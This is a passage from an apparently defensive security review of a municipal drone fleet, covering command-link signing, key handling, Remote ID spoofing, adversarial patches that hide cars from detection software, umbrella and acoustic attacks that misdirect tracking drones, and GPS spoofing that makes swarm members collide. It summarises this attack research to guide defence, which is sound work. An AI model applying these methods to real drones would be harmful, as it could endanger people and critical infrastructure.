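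Encryption can also end before a message reaches its destination. A 5G network encrypts the radio signal, but its base station decrypts each message before passing it on. In *When Connectivity Is Not Enough*, Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone receiving orders over 5G and altered its navigation orders at a base station that they assumed an attacker already controlled. The drone followed the altered orders while the ground station showed a normal session. Encrypting the next stretch of the network did not help, because the orders had already been altered. MAVLink signing between the ground station and the drone blocked them.

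The experiment shows that encrypting the mobile network isn't enough to answer the city's question. It doesn't show that base stations are easy to compromise, and Sonaglio and colleagues don't claim that they are. In their tests, orders took about 19 to 20 milliseconds to arrive whether or not they were signed. Signing requires accurate clocks, however. When the researchers set the ground station's clock back to 2020, the drone rejected its legitimate orders. Satellite spoofing can falsify time as well as position, so the acceptance test should include a drone with the wrong time.

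### Whether the drone authenticates messages by default

By default, two widely used open-source flight control programs, PX4 and ArduPilot, do not check who is sending commands. According to PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, messages are unauthenticated and unencrypted by default, a deliberate choice meant for development and testing. ArduPilot's *Security* makes the user responsible for securing the command link and treats the ground station as trusted unless message signing is on.

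On 31 March 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory, *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), about PX4 leaving message signing off by default. Without signing, anyone who can reach the link can send the drone any message, including ones that give access to the flight computer. Turning on message signing fixes this. NVD's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records CISA's severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The advisory lists transport, emergency services and the defence industry as affected sectors and describes PX4 as in use worldwide.

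This advisory is unusual because it concerns a documented choice rather than a programming mistake. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *[Control systems] CISA ICS security advisories (AV26–324)* (2026) names version 1.16.0, but PX4 describes the same default in its guide for version 1.17. A city that only installs the newer version would still have the problem. PX4 assigns securing the link to the integrator, the company that builds the software into a finished drone. The contract should name that company, or each party may assume that another has secured the link.

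The city can use a radio or private network connection that encrypts and authenticates all traffic, MAVLink signing, or both. Signing leaves messages readable, and a few safety messages get through unsigned. The signing protocol was audited when it was drafted, but nobody has audited PX4's implementation of it. Authenticated encryption is therefore the better main protection, provided it covers the whole path from the ground station to the drone. Signing adds protection where an intermediate machine has to decrypt the traffic.

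Small consumer drones leave the buyer with less choice. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026) summarises earlier research that found unencrypted command channels and exposed video in Holy Stone drones, and weak settings in their apps. Researchers in Bochum and Saarbrücken tested four DJI models, the Mini 2, Air 2, Mavic 2 and Mavic 3, and documented 16 vulnerabilities. Some of these let an attacker change a drone's serial number or logs, override restrictions on where it could fly, or crash it in flight, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI* (2023). The team told DJI before publishing, and DJI fixed the flaws. The city benefits from such fixes only if it installs them, so it should check the software version on every aircraft, including spares.

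A reviewer can test whether the drone authenticates commands while it is on the ground with its propellers off. An engineer connects a ground station without a key and sends a harmless command. If the drone carries out the command, authentication is off, even if the manufacturer advertises it. The engineer should repeat the test after each repair and software update, since either may restore the original settings.

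### Who holds the keys

PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* describes a single signing key shared by the ground station, the flight computer and any other onboard computer or camera that exchanges MAVLink messages with them. Because each of these devices can sign as any other, a valid signature proves that a message came from a device with the key, but not which one.

If each of the city's 20 drones has three devices that use the key (a flight computer, a second computer and a camera), and two ground stations also use it, 62 devices hold the key. A repair technician who copied it from one camera could sign commands to the whole fleet. The city can avoid this by giving each drone its own key. Common MAVLink software supports a separate key for each link, so this should be feasible if each drone has its own link to the ground station.

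The city also has to decide who creates the keys. If the supplier does, its staff may keep copies, and a burglary there could expose every customer's keys. If the city does, it needs someone who can generate them randomly, load them by cable before the drones first join a network, and store a backup. If every copy is lost, PX4 by design allows recovery only through physical access to the aircraft.

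One warning sign is a supplier who cannot list the devices and people that hold a key. Another is an order in a drone's log that no ground station sent, because someone else may have signed it. If the drone's log and the ground station's log show the same order with different contents, something changed it in transit. The reviewer should make sure that software compares the two logs, because a supervisor will not do it for 150 flights a day.

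### The drone video intercepted in Iraq

The best-known failure to protect a drone's link was partly due to the difficulty of distributing encryption keys. In December 2009, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that militants in Iraq and Afghanistan had used inexpensive, commercially available software to intercept unencrypted video sent from US drones to the ground. De Luce (2009), in *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones*, reports that there was no evidence that the militants could control the drones or interfere with their flight.

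De Luce dates the military's first evidence of the interceptions to July 2009, but IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* dates the first captured laptop containing drone video to December 2008 and further ones to July 2009. The Pentagon had by then known of the weakness for years. Members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed it in 2004 and 2005, mainly because they feared that Russia or China might doctor the video and mislead commanders. Officials assumed that insurgents could not exploit the flaw, and senior members of the staff dismissed the concerns.

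Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, suggested in *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009) why the Predator drone lacked video encryption. Encryption equipment was uncommon when the aircraft appeared in the mid-1990s, it would have added cost and weight, and keys were hard to manage. The drone broadcast its video to many ground stations, and each would have needed a key. With a simple scheme, an enemy who captured one station could decrypt everything, while a complicated scheme might leave soldiers unable to load the right key and see the video. Bellovin described the choice as one between lives lost to interception and lives lost to failures of key management, and noted that the balance had shifted as interception became easier.

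By then the fix was expensive, because adding encryption to the ten-year-old system meant upgrading several of the components that linked the drones to the ground (*US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents*, 2009). One defence official told reporters that the military had already dealt with the problem, but others said they were still working on encrypting every feed in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Signing would not have stopped the militants, because signed video remains readable. The city needs authentication for its orders and encryption for its video, and a supplier who offers one may not have provided the other. An eavesdropper who only listens leaves no trace in a drone's logs, and the US military learned of the militants' interception from captured laptops. The reviewer therefore has to check the encryption settings directly rather than wait for signs of trouble.

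### Revoking one drone's keys

One of the city's drones will eventually fall into a river or disappear from a van. The consequences depend on how the city distributed its cryptographic keys.

| Arrangement | What a finder could do with the stolen key | What the city has to do |
|---|---|---|
| One key for the fleet | Sign orders to the other 19 drones | Replace the key on all 19 and at every ground station |
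| One key per drone | Pose as the missing drone | Delete that drone's key from the ground stations |
| One key per drone, inside a tamper-resistant chip | Probably nothing, if the chip resists extraction | Delete the key anyway |

PX4 stores its key on a removable memory card, which anyone holding the drone can read. It can't replace keys automatically, and it rejects key changes while the motors are armed. That rule prevents an attacker from changing the key in flight, but the city also has to land its drones to change it. At ten minutes per aircraft, replacing a shared key on 19 drones would take one technician more than three hours.

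Researchers have proposed going further by deriving each drone's identity from tiny manufacturing differences in its hardware, as in *Securing Cross-Domain Internet of Drones* (2025). The paper's security analysis assumes that an attacker can capture a drone and try to clone it or read its memory, which is the right assumption for the military fleet. This automated check examines the protocol's logic but cannot show that a real chip would withstand attack in an enemy laboratory, so a military buyer should also ask for physical tests.

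An army that loses drones every day has to revoke keys routinely. Each drone could carry keys valid for one mission, so that any keys the enemy recovers from a wreck expire within hours, even if nobody reports the loss. The city can manage with a phone number that someone answers at night and the authority to delete a key at once. The reviewer can test revocation by declaring a drone stolen without warning and checking that it can no longer connect an hour later.

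### What a compromised ground station can do

Signing and encryption don't stop an intruder who controls the ground station, because the intruder's orders carry valid signatures and the drones obey them. ArduPilot reminds users that a ground station's normal powers include switching off a drone's motors in mid-air and flying it into the ground.

Aleks (2026) audited six widely used ground-control and connecting programs and reported in October that a compromised drone could also be used to take over its ground station. ArduPilot advises caution when connecting to vehicles of unknown origin, and the city should apply this advice to its own drones when it recovers them after a theft or gets them back from an outside repair shop.

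The city can run the ground station on a computer used for nothing else, not even e-mail or web browsing. It can also split the fleet among several stations. With four stations and separate keys, a single intrusion would expose five drones instead of 20, but the city would have four computers to protect. People who only need to watch, such as a fire chief, can have a connection that carries video and status reports but no orders.

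These measures reduce the chance of an intrusion or the number of drones it affects. Limits stored on the aircraft can reduce the harm from each order. ArduPilot lets manufacturers lock chosen settings, and the city could ask for a maximum height and a flight boundary that the ground station cannot alter. It could also require a second person to approve orders that are dangerous in any circumstances, such as stopping the motors in flight. But a supervisor may need to stop a runaway drone quickly, so a sensible compromise is to allow an immediate emergency landing but require approval for a motor shutdown. Software updates need their own signatures, since an intruder who could replace the flight software could remove the limits.

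Signs of a compromised station include orders that no supervisor remembers giving, connections outside working hours, and settings that change between flights. An intruder may be able to edit the station's own records, so the drones' logs should go to a separate computer that the station cannot write to.

### When the link is lost

A drone that loses its link can hover, fly home, land or finish its planned route. Whichever failsafe the city chooses, the drone first needs a rule for deciding that the link has failed, and a link can appear to work when it doesn't.

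Sonaglio and colleagues sent orders to a drone over commercial Nokia network equipment while another device competed with it for capacity. The drone missed 12 of 210 orders in one test and 34 of 209 in another, although it stayed connected throughout. In the first test, half of the completed round trips took less than 25 milliseconds, but the slowest one per cent took 600 milliseconds or more. A supervisor who saw only the typical delay would not notice the problem. In a simulated network, separating the drone's traffic from other subscribers' and filtering unwanted traffic dealt with the problem without adding measurable delay. The city would have to ask its phone company for the same protection.

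The supervisor's screen should show the age of the last authenticated status report and whether the drone has confirmed the last order. If a drone is flying at 10 metres per second and its last report is three seconds old, it is 30 metres from its position on the map.

Setting the time limit before a failsafe begins involves a trade-off. Suppose one flight in 20 has a pause longer than three seconds, and one in 500 has a pause longer than ten. With a three-second limit, the city's 150 daily flights would produce seven or eight failsafes a day. A ten-second limit would reduce that to about one every three days, but a drone could fly 100 metres before reacting. The drone could use both limits, slowing down after three seconds and starting its full failsafe after ten.

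If a drone loses its link during a rural inspection, finishing the approved route may be as safe as turning back over the same ground. On an emergency call, a helicopter may arrive or the fire may spread while the supervisor cannot redirect the drone, so it should leave by a route the city has cleared in advance. An outage at the phone company could send all 20 drones home at once, and they would need different heights and a landing order. A second link, such as direct radio, makes a complete loss of contact less likely. It needs the same authentication as the first, because an attacker can choose to attack the weaker link.

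Testing beside the depot will miss some failures. In another experiment by Sonaglio and colleagues, parts of the simulated network's control software were not working. The drone stayed connected until it moved from one base station to the next, then lost contact, entered its failsafe and abandoned the mission. The city should fly its test routes from end to end and record where each pause occurs. Repeated failsafes at one spot suggest poor coverage or interference there. When a link comes back, the drone should report its status and wait for a new order. If it carries out an order the supervisor sent before the outage, its check for old orders has failed.

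### The dispute over Remote ID

Remote ID serves police officers and other pilots, who have no right to command the drone. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) lists what a standard US drone must broadcast: a serial number or temporary session number, the position and height of both the drone and its control station, the drone's velocity, the time, and the drone's emergency status. Many small drones cannot reliably detect nearby aircraft with their own sensors, so these broadcasts can also help them avoid collisions.

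The first dispute was over disclosing the control station's position. Tyler Brennan, a drone user, and RaceDayQuads, the shop Brennan owns, sued the FAA, arguing that its Remote ID rule amounted to constant, warrantless surveillance. They said police could follow pilots in public or learn where they live, according to Bloomberg Law's *FAA Rule Requiring Remote ID of Drones Deemed Constitutional*. The D.C. Circuit (2022) rejected the challenge, holding that drones almost always fly in public and that showing the operator's location during a flight violates no reasonable expectation of privacy. Judge Cornelia Pillard called this limited sharing a "far cry" from continuous surveillance.

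The ruling answers the claim about government searches well, but others can also receive these broadcasts. When researchers in Bochum and Saarbrücken examined DroneID, DJI's own tracking broadcast, they found that practically anyone could read the positions of the drone and its pilot. This matters little for the city's usual flights, because the control station is in a known municipal building. It matters more when a police officer launches a drone from a parked car near an armed suspect. A military operator near the front could not accept such a broadcast.

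The second objection is that the broadcast can be false. The IETF's *DRIP Auth Formats* (2024), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, states that observers cannot tell whether a message came from the drone or from another transmitter in range. Veara, Moy and colleagues (2025), in *TBRD*, warn that false or repeated broadcasts could trigger alarms near a restricted area or make a law-abiding operator appear to be flying there. They also present the argument for the current system, which is that open, simple broadcasts work with everyone's equipment and authentication adds complexity that could interfere with this.

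Several proposals aim to make the broadcast harder to forge while keeping it open. The existing industry standard has an optional signature, but observers need an internet connection to check it. *RFC 9575* (Wiethuechter, Card and Moskowitz) defines signed messages that observers can check offline. A single signature can cover messages the drone has recently sent, which reduces the traffic that signing adds.

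Veara and colleagues borrow the delayed release of keys from Galileo's OSNMA. This cut signing time from 1.2 seconds to ten milliseconds in their tests, which is important for a drone that broadcasts every second. It also halved the data that authentication adds. Their design blocked false broadcasts in a simulation with four drones. However, an observer has to wait for the next key to verify a message, and a drone that flies longer than planned runs out of keys and goes back to sending unauthenticated messages.

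A signature shows who sent the message but not whether the position in it is true. A drone with a spoofed satellite receiver would put a valid signature on a wrong position, a case that Veara and colleagues exclude from their design. *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* (2026) checks the claimed position against the strength of the received signal, so the two methods would complement each other. Neither detects a drone that broadcasts nothing, which is the obvious choice for someone who wants to stay hidden.

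A signed message can still reveal where the operator is, so signing does not settle the privacy dispute either. Temporary session numbers make it harder to link one flight to the next, but they leave the operator's position visible. Researchers have also proposed blurring the positions, which would protect operators but make it harder for police to find them.

Until authenticated broadcasts are common, the city's drones should treat a Remote ID message as a reason for caution. A drone could slow down and alert its supervisor when another aircraft appears close, but it should not swerve towards a building because of an unauthenticated message. Police should also look for a second source, such as a camera or radar, before accusing the registered operator. Whether they may then take over the drone is a separate legal question.

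## Checking whether the sensor data can be believed

A drone can produce misleading data even when it has the correct position and accepts commands only from its operator. For example, an engineer may order a repair based on a photograph in which software has drawn a red box around an insulator. The reviewer must check whether such a photograph can be false and whether the software can misinterpret a genuine one.

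Data can become false in four places: the scene in front of the camera, the sensor, the transmission to the ground, and the stored record.

| Where | Example | What the reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | A dummy weapon, or a printed pattern that hides a car from recognition software | A genuine, unaltered image that leads to a wrong finding. A view from another side or a visit on foot contradicts it |
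| Sensor | Sound that disturbs the camera mount | Camera movements that do not match the aircraft's, or a tracking box that jumps to another object |
| Transmission | Someone replaces live video or repeats an old recording | A copy on the ground that differs from the one on the drone's memory card |
| Stored record | Someone edits or deletes a photograph | A file that no longer matches its signature, or a gap in the numbering |

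Ordinary faults can leave the same signs as an attack. Low sun dazzles cameras and weak links drop frames, so each sign is a reason to investigate but does not prove an attack.

### Decoys and printed patterns

A false scene is the hardest case to detect, because the camera, the link and the archive all work correctly. The military fleet has to expect false scenes every day. In December 2026, *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (Defense Express) described dummy weapons that Russian forces had left in plain view, near real ones that were much better hidden. A month earlier, *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reported mannequins in trenches. Such reports cover only decoys that somebody recognised, so they can't show how often decoys succeed.

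There is even less evidence about how decoys affect recognition software. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) argues that armies should design decoys to mislead the software as well as the enemy commander, but calls the effect on software "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin runs a company that makes decoys.

Maurin did observe how people react to a false report. In January 2025, near Pokrovsk, Maurin made a fake radio call for help, pretending to be in a trench when the Ukrainians did not know which side held it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers leaving a bunker to check, apparently with a prisoner. The Ukrainians learned from this reaction who held the trench. An army that acts immediately on everything its drones report can give away information in the same way, so its commander should consider what a response would reveal.

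Printed patterns are meant to mislead the software, though a person may still see the object clearly. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, studied patterns that hide cars from software that detects them in aerial images. The software gives each possible car a confidence score for whether an object is there, and a computer adjusted the patterns to lower that score. In digitally edited images, patterns around the car cut the score by 86% on average, and a pattern on the roof by 73%.

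In photographs of real cars, the roof patterns lowered the score more than the patterns around the car did, the reverse of the result on edited images. At a street site, the score fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level with the roof patterns, and to 43% in one test and 75% in another with the patterns around the car. These measurements may not be new, since the table reporting them cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues. A supplier who tested only on edited images would have prepared for the less dangerous pattern. *Securing Unmanned Devices in Critical Infrastructure* treats this gap between simulated and real perception as a general problem for drones.

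The attacker in the experiment had full knowledge of the detection program, YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. The physical tests used three cars. The city's software is probably newer and harder for outsiders to inspect, so these percentages do not predict how it would perform.

The comparison tests in the same study may matter more to the city. On ordinary images, the program scored 56 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection accuracy. A random pattern on the roof reduced the score to 20, and a pattern optimised to deceive the program reduced it to 6. Simulated weather alone reduced it to 34. An unusual roof or fog could therefore hide a car even without an attacker. The reviewer should ask for detection rates in rain, fog and low sun, using objects photographed from the air.

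### Drones that follow the wrong target

Some drones can follow a person or vehicle by themselves. The software draws a box around the target in each video frame, and many drones judge distance by the size of that box. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer.

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, exploited this with a printed umbrella. The tracking software locked onto a small part of the pattern, so the box shrank and the drone approached. The researchers flew three consumer models ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 metres away, came within nine metres in six flights and within six metres in three, but never hit the umbrella. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir normally follow at about two metres. The Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir in eight.

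Only one of the umbrella designs deceived the commercial drones. The paper's 100% success rates come from the researchers' own drone, which ran tracking software they knew in full. For safety, a person carried that drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it. The flown tests are better evidence, although ten flights per model leave a wide margin of error.

Xie and colleagues also tested published alarm systems against their patterns. One raised an alarm on 61% of the video frames it checked when they had not designed the pattern to evade it, but on 3% when they had. Another went off 66% of the time for an ordinary umbrella. A high detection rate means little unless the testers also tried to defeat the alarm and counted false alarms on everyday objects. *Securing Unmanned Devices in Critical Infrastructure* cites a review by Islam and colleagues that found a similar weakness in intrusion-detection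 software, whose accuracy often exceeds 99% but falls substantially on data from another source.

The city's inspection drones photograph pylons and don't need to follow anyone. On emergency calls, the supervisor points the camera, but a police force might want the drone to follow a fleeing suspect automatically. If the city allows this, a separate distance sensor should enforce a minimum distance from people, so that the drone doesn't fly into someone if the camera locks onto the wrong thing.

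An attacker can also cause a tracking error by disturbing the sensor. A drone's camera usually hangs in a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses gyroscopes to keep the picture steady. Certain sounds make these gyroscopes register false movement, and the gimbal turns the camera to correct for it. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used this effect to make tracking software switch from one person or vehicle to another nearby.

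In simulation, with five tracking programs and two commercial gimbals, the attack made the software switch targets in 75% of trials and lose its target in another 19%. In physical tests, it caused a switch or a loss in 95.5% of trials, but ten of the eleven arrangements used a drone on a bench. In the other, the drone hovered at about five metres with the researchers' device attached to its camera mount. The attack caused a switch in 60% of those trials and a switch or a loss in 80%.

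These figures do not show that a bystander could redirect a passing drone. In bench tests, sound also worked through the air, but the loudspeaker was about ten centimetres from the gimbal. Li and colleagues suggest that other equipment could reach much farther, but they did not test it against a flying drone. They also left crowded scenes for later work. For now, the city has more reason to worry about who can touch its drones during maintenance than about bystanders, and its inspections should include the camera mount.

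The software's confidence in its target stayed about the same after it switched to another one, so a supervisor can't rely on a high confidence figure to show that the drone is following the right target. Programs designed to cope with camera movement or similar-looking objects often switched more, because they kept following a target, even a wrong one. Simpler programs lost the target instead, which is at least obvious. After any sudden camera movement, the supervisor should confirm that the drone is still following the right person before the police act on its video.

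Filming at 60 frames per second instead of 30 made the simulated attack less successful. Insulating the gyroscopes from sound would address the cause, but it is costly and often requires a new gimbal. Software can instead compare the movement in the video with the gyroscope readings. Li and colleagues consider this promising because it is cheap and light, though they warn that a sophisticated attacker could get around it.

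### Altered video and altered records

The third place where data can be tampered with is on its way to the ground. Sharifi and colleagues write that drones often send video unencrypted. An enemy may then be able to alter the video as well as watch it, as American officers feared before the interceptions in Iraq. Authenticating each part of the video, together with its timestamp and sequence number, would expose altered pictures and old recordings passed off as live.

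After a drone lands, software can compare the files on its memory card with those in the cloud. The comparison must tolerate more differences in live video, because drones compress it and a poor link can lose frames. The city could therefore use live video to direct a fire engine, but require the original file before it orders a costly repair or uses the video as evidence. The comparison is impossible if the drone never comes back, which is common for the military fleet.

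People authorised to handle the stored record can also falsify it. The war in Ukraine offers a current example, although the published accounts do not say that drones filmed the videos. Bern (2026), in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, reports that Russian sources increasingly use AI-generated and AI-altered videos to claim territory that Russia has not taken. Bern's organisation, the Institute for the Study of War, found at least 35 suspect videos from June to August 2026 and judged ten of them fake with high confidence, according to UNN's summary of a *Financial Times* report (2026). Military bloggers spread most of the earlier videos, but such videos now also appear in announcements by Russia's defence ministry.

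Some altered videos may have misled Russia's own command. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) relays an account that the army removed an officer for presenting altered videos as proof of advances that never happened. The institute treats the dismissal as unconfirmed. If the account is right, the person responsible for the report falsified it, so protecting the radio link would not have helped.

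The city could face a milder version. A contractor paid per pylon might submit last year's photographs with new dates, or delete one showing damage the contractor should have found. The reviewer should ask who can edit or delete files, and whether those people gain from what the files show.

### What a signature on a photograph proves

The main defence against altered records is to sign each photograph inside the camera when it is taken. The camera computes a short digital fingerprint of the image, together with the time, position and running number, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create one, whereas a shared key, as in MAVLink signing, allows both.

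The signature check fails if someone later changes a single pixel or the date. It also fails after harmless edits, such as cropping or compression, so the city has to keep the signed original and link every edited copy to it. If someone deletes a photograph but later photographs survive, a gap in the running numbers shows that one is missing.

To protect the whole archive, each new log entry can contain the fingerprint of the one before, so that changing an old entry breaks every link after it. An administrator with full access could still rebuild the entire chain, so the department should send the latest fingerprint to someone outside it every day. *Securing Unmanned Devices in Critical Infrastructure* discusses anchoring logs in a blockchain for this purpose. For one city, a daily message to its auditor would provide much the same protection with less equipment.

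As with Remote ID, a signature proves where a file came from but not that what it shows is real. A photo of a dummy launcher can carry a valid signature. If a thief extracts the key from a stolen drone, the signature no longer proves where the file came from either.

An authentic picture can also be out of date. According to UNN's summary, one of the *Financial Times*' sources said that Russian claims of captured positions pass through several levels of command, and that the troops have already retreated by the time everyone has reported. A map based on an authentic, signed video of soldiers in a village that morning would have been wrong by the evening. Each mark on the military fleet's shared map should therefore show when a drone last saw the object, and expire if no drone sees the object again.

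### Second sensors and human checks

A different kind of sensor can expose some false scenes. An unheated mannequin resembles a soldier in an ordinary photograph but looks cold in a thermal image. A depth sensor shows that a printed picture is flat. But decoy makers take such checks into account. Maurin describes cheap Russian decoy drones, made of foam or wood, that carry a device to make them look like armed drones on radar.

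Two sensors can also disagree when neither is wrong. A crack in an insulator may show only in a photograph, and an overheated joint only in a thermal image. The supplier should state which findings both sensors ought to confirm, or the fleet will either raise constant alarms or ignore real conflicts. Two cameras on one gimbal are not fully independent, because the sound attack would turn both.

People can use context that software lacks. An engineer may know that a crew replaced an insulator last week, and a dispatcher can ask the caller whether the smoke is still visible. But people check data slowly. If the city's inspections produced 30,000 photographs a day and an engineer spent five seconds on each, checking one day's photographs would take about 42 hours.

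Checking a random sample of 300 photographs that the software had passed as showing no damage would take 25 minutes. If 1% of the passed photographs did show damage, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a persistent fault in the software, but a poor defence against somebody who alters a single photograph, which would have only about a 1% chance of being in the sample. The city can require a person to check any finding that would send armed police or shut down a line, and use sampling for the rest.

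In an emergency, the supervisor has no time to search an archive but can move the drone and look from another side. Sending a second drone seems even better, though it adds less if both drones can make the same mistake.

### How much three matching reports are worth

Suppose 1% of the scenes a drone photographs contain a hazard, such as a cracked insulator. The drone reports 90% of the hazards, but also reports a hazard in 5% of the harmless scenes. In 10,000 scenes, it would correctly report 90 of the 100 hazards and falsely report 495 hazards in the 9,900 harmless scenes. Only 90 of its 585 reports would be right, so after a single report, the chance that a hazard is present is about 15%.

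Most of the drone's hazard reports are wrong, even though it is described as 90% reliable, because harmless scenes are so much more common than hazards. If the same drone flew to a call where a hazard was 30% likely beforehand, one report would raise the probability to 89%.

More drones help if their errors are independent, meaning that one drone's mistake about a scene makes a mistake by another no more likely. For *n* matching reports, the calculation is:

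odds of a hazard = (1/99) × (0.90/0.05)ⁿ

The first term gives the odds before any report, one hazard for every 99 harmless scenes. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 18. Three reports give odds of about 59 to 1, or a probability of 98%.

If all three drones share one fault, such as the same recognition software misreading the same shadow, the second and third reports add no information and the figure stays at 15%. Real fleets probably fall in between. The middle column of the table assumes that a fifth of each drone's false alarms come from a cause that affects all of them at once, and that their other errors are independent.

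| Matching reports | All errors independent | A fifth of false alarms shared | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 77% | 41% | 15% |
| 3 | 98% | 42% | 15% |

Even this modest overlap removes most of the benefit, and the third drone adds almost nothing. The city would gain more from a thermal camera or an engineer with binoculars than from another identical drone. A decoy is worse because it can deceive every camera that sees it. The 5% false-alarm rate doesn't account for decoys, since it comes from scenes that nobody had arranged to deceive the cameras.

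The supplier can measure how often the drones' false alarms coincide before the city relies on their reports. Three drones each photograph the same 1,000 pylons, which engineers have found sound, and the supplier counts how often all three report the same hazard. If their errors are independent, this should happen about once in 8,000 pylons, so the count will most likely be zero. If all three drones share a fifth of their false alarms, the count will be about ten.

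## Checking how one faulty drone affects the others

When three drones misread the same shadow, they send the same false report, but each still flies safely. In a swarm, each drone steers partly by the positions its neighbours report, so one drone's error can also change how the others fly. The city's 20 drones are not a swarm, because they follow separate routes from a central plan. They could become one if the supplier sold the city a swarm mode, for instance to search a park for a missing child. An army has more reason than a city to want such a mode. If a fleet can fly as a swarm, the reviewer needs to know how one wrong position would affect the rest and what could make all the drones wrong at once.

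### How a swarm holds together

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, describe a loop that each drone in a swarm repeats throughout the flight. The drone estimates its position and velocity from its sensors and sends both to the other drones. It uses their messages to work out how far away each neighbour is and how that distance is changing. It then calculates its next movement without orders from a central computer.

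In that calculation, the drone adds up three velocities. One points towards the destination, another away from anything too close, to avoid collisions, and a third towards any neighbour that seems to have drifted too far off, to keep the group together. The drone flies in the resulting direction. These aims often conflict, so the designers have to decide how much weight each one gets.

Suppose a formation approaches a mast, with one drone about to pass it on the left and the others on the right. One of the others picks up a false satellite signal and reports itself several metres farther to the right. The gap between them seems to have grown, so the drone on the left adds a pull to the right, towards the mast, to close it. If that pull outweighs the push away from the mast, the drone hits the mast.

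The drone that crashes has a working receiver and correct software. A message from a genuine member of the fleet misled it, and that message could carry a valid signature. An investigator who examined only the wreck would find nothing wrong, so the city would have to preserve the logs of every drone that was in the air.

Defences built for single drones may also miss the error. Yao and colleagues write that most of them ignore deviations below ten metres, which look like ordinary GPS error. In the earlier example, where the normal discrepancy has a standard deviation of three metres, a five-metre offset gives a d² of about 2.8, far below both alarm thresholds. An offset that small rarely matters to a drone flying alone but can matter a great deal in a tight formation.

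### Testing two swarm algorithms

Yao and colleagues built two tools, SwarmFuzzGraph and SwarmFuzzBinary, to find this weakness before a swarm flies. Both use fuzzing, which means running a program many times with altered inputs until something fails. The researchers used the tools in a simulator to test two published control algorithms. The Vicsek algorithm guides a swarm to a destination, while the Olfati-Saber algorithm guides it in exploring an area with obstacles. The simulated swarms had 5, 10 or 15 drones, and the false position was off by 5 or 10 metres. Each tool ran 100 missions for each of these six combinations.

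SwarmFuzzGraph found the weakness in an average of 48.8% of the missions that used the Vicsek algorithm, and in none that used Olfati-Saber. SwarmFuzzBinary found it in 60.2% of the Vicsek missions and 86.5% of the Olfati-Saber missions. A mission counts if the tool found at least one case in which a drone's false position made another drone collide or stop making progress. Crashes by the drone with the false position do not count. Without interference, no mission ended in a collision.

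The percentages are therefore not the chance that an attack would succeed. A tool can rerun the same mission with different settings until something goes wrong, whereas an attacker would have to get it right on a real flight. The results for SwarmFuzzBinary show how much the size of the swarm matters:

| Drones in the swarm | Vicsek, 5 m offset | Vicsek, 10 m offset | Olfati-Saber, 5 m offset | Olfati-Saber, 10 m offset |
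|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 49% | 61% | 75% |
| 10 | 42% | 65% | 87% | 99% |
| 15 | 83% | 94% | 97% | 100% |

Yao and colleagues say larger swarms fared worse because they were denser. The drones started within the same 50-metre range regardless of swarm size, so 15 of them had less room to avoid one another. Larger swarms probably also fared worse because they have more combinations of one drone with a false position and another it might affect. Five drones form 20 such combinations and 15 form 210, which gives the search about ten times as many chances to find a failure. The experiment can't show whether 15 widely spaced drones would be more fragile than five.

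SwarmFuzzGraph found no faults in an algorithm in which SwarmFuzzBinary then found failures in most missions. A supplier whose test report lists no faults should therefore also show that the test can detect a known fault in the same kind of algorithm.

Vicsek gives staying together more weight than avoiding collisions, and its drones hit the obstacle, while Olfati-Saber puts avoidance first, and its drones hit each other. In one case, a drone hemmed in by its neighbours stopped in front of an obstacle, and another flew into the stopped drone. Giving avoidance more weight therefore does not solve the problem by itself. The higher percentages for Olfati-Saber do not mean it is the worse algorithm, since its missions had 14 obstacles and Vicsek's had one.

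The researchers assumed an attacker who can falsify one drone's position and who knows the control algorithm, the swarm's route and the obstacle's location. The attacker cannot read or change messages between drones, or add a drone to the swarm. Anyone can predict the route of a power-line inspection from the pylons, but an attacker is less likely to know the route to an emergency call. Misleading only one drone in a tight formation is harder, and Yao and colleagues accept that a false signal might slightly affect others.

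They also changed the positions in software instead of by radio, left out wind, and used algorithms that rely on satellite position alone to avoid collisions. A drone that can detect the mast with its own sensor should do better. The study is good evidence that respected designs contain this weakness, but it gives little indication of how often a swarm in service would crash because of it.

Yao and colleagues advise designers to allow for sensor errors when they set the weights, to check satellite positions against other sensors, and to plan the formations of large swarms carefully. Missions that pass close to obstacles may need stricter protection against spoofing. A designer could also let an onboard distance sensor override the formation whenever something is near, and limit how much any one neighbour can influence a drone's movement. The simplest remedy is to keep the drones farther apart.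 A ten-metre error will not make two drones collide if they keep 50 metres apart, and a search of a park could probably use that spacing with little loss.

### How many faulty members a swarm can tolerate

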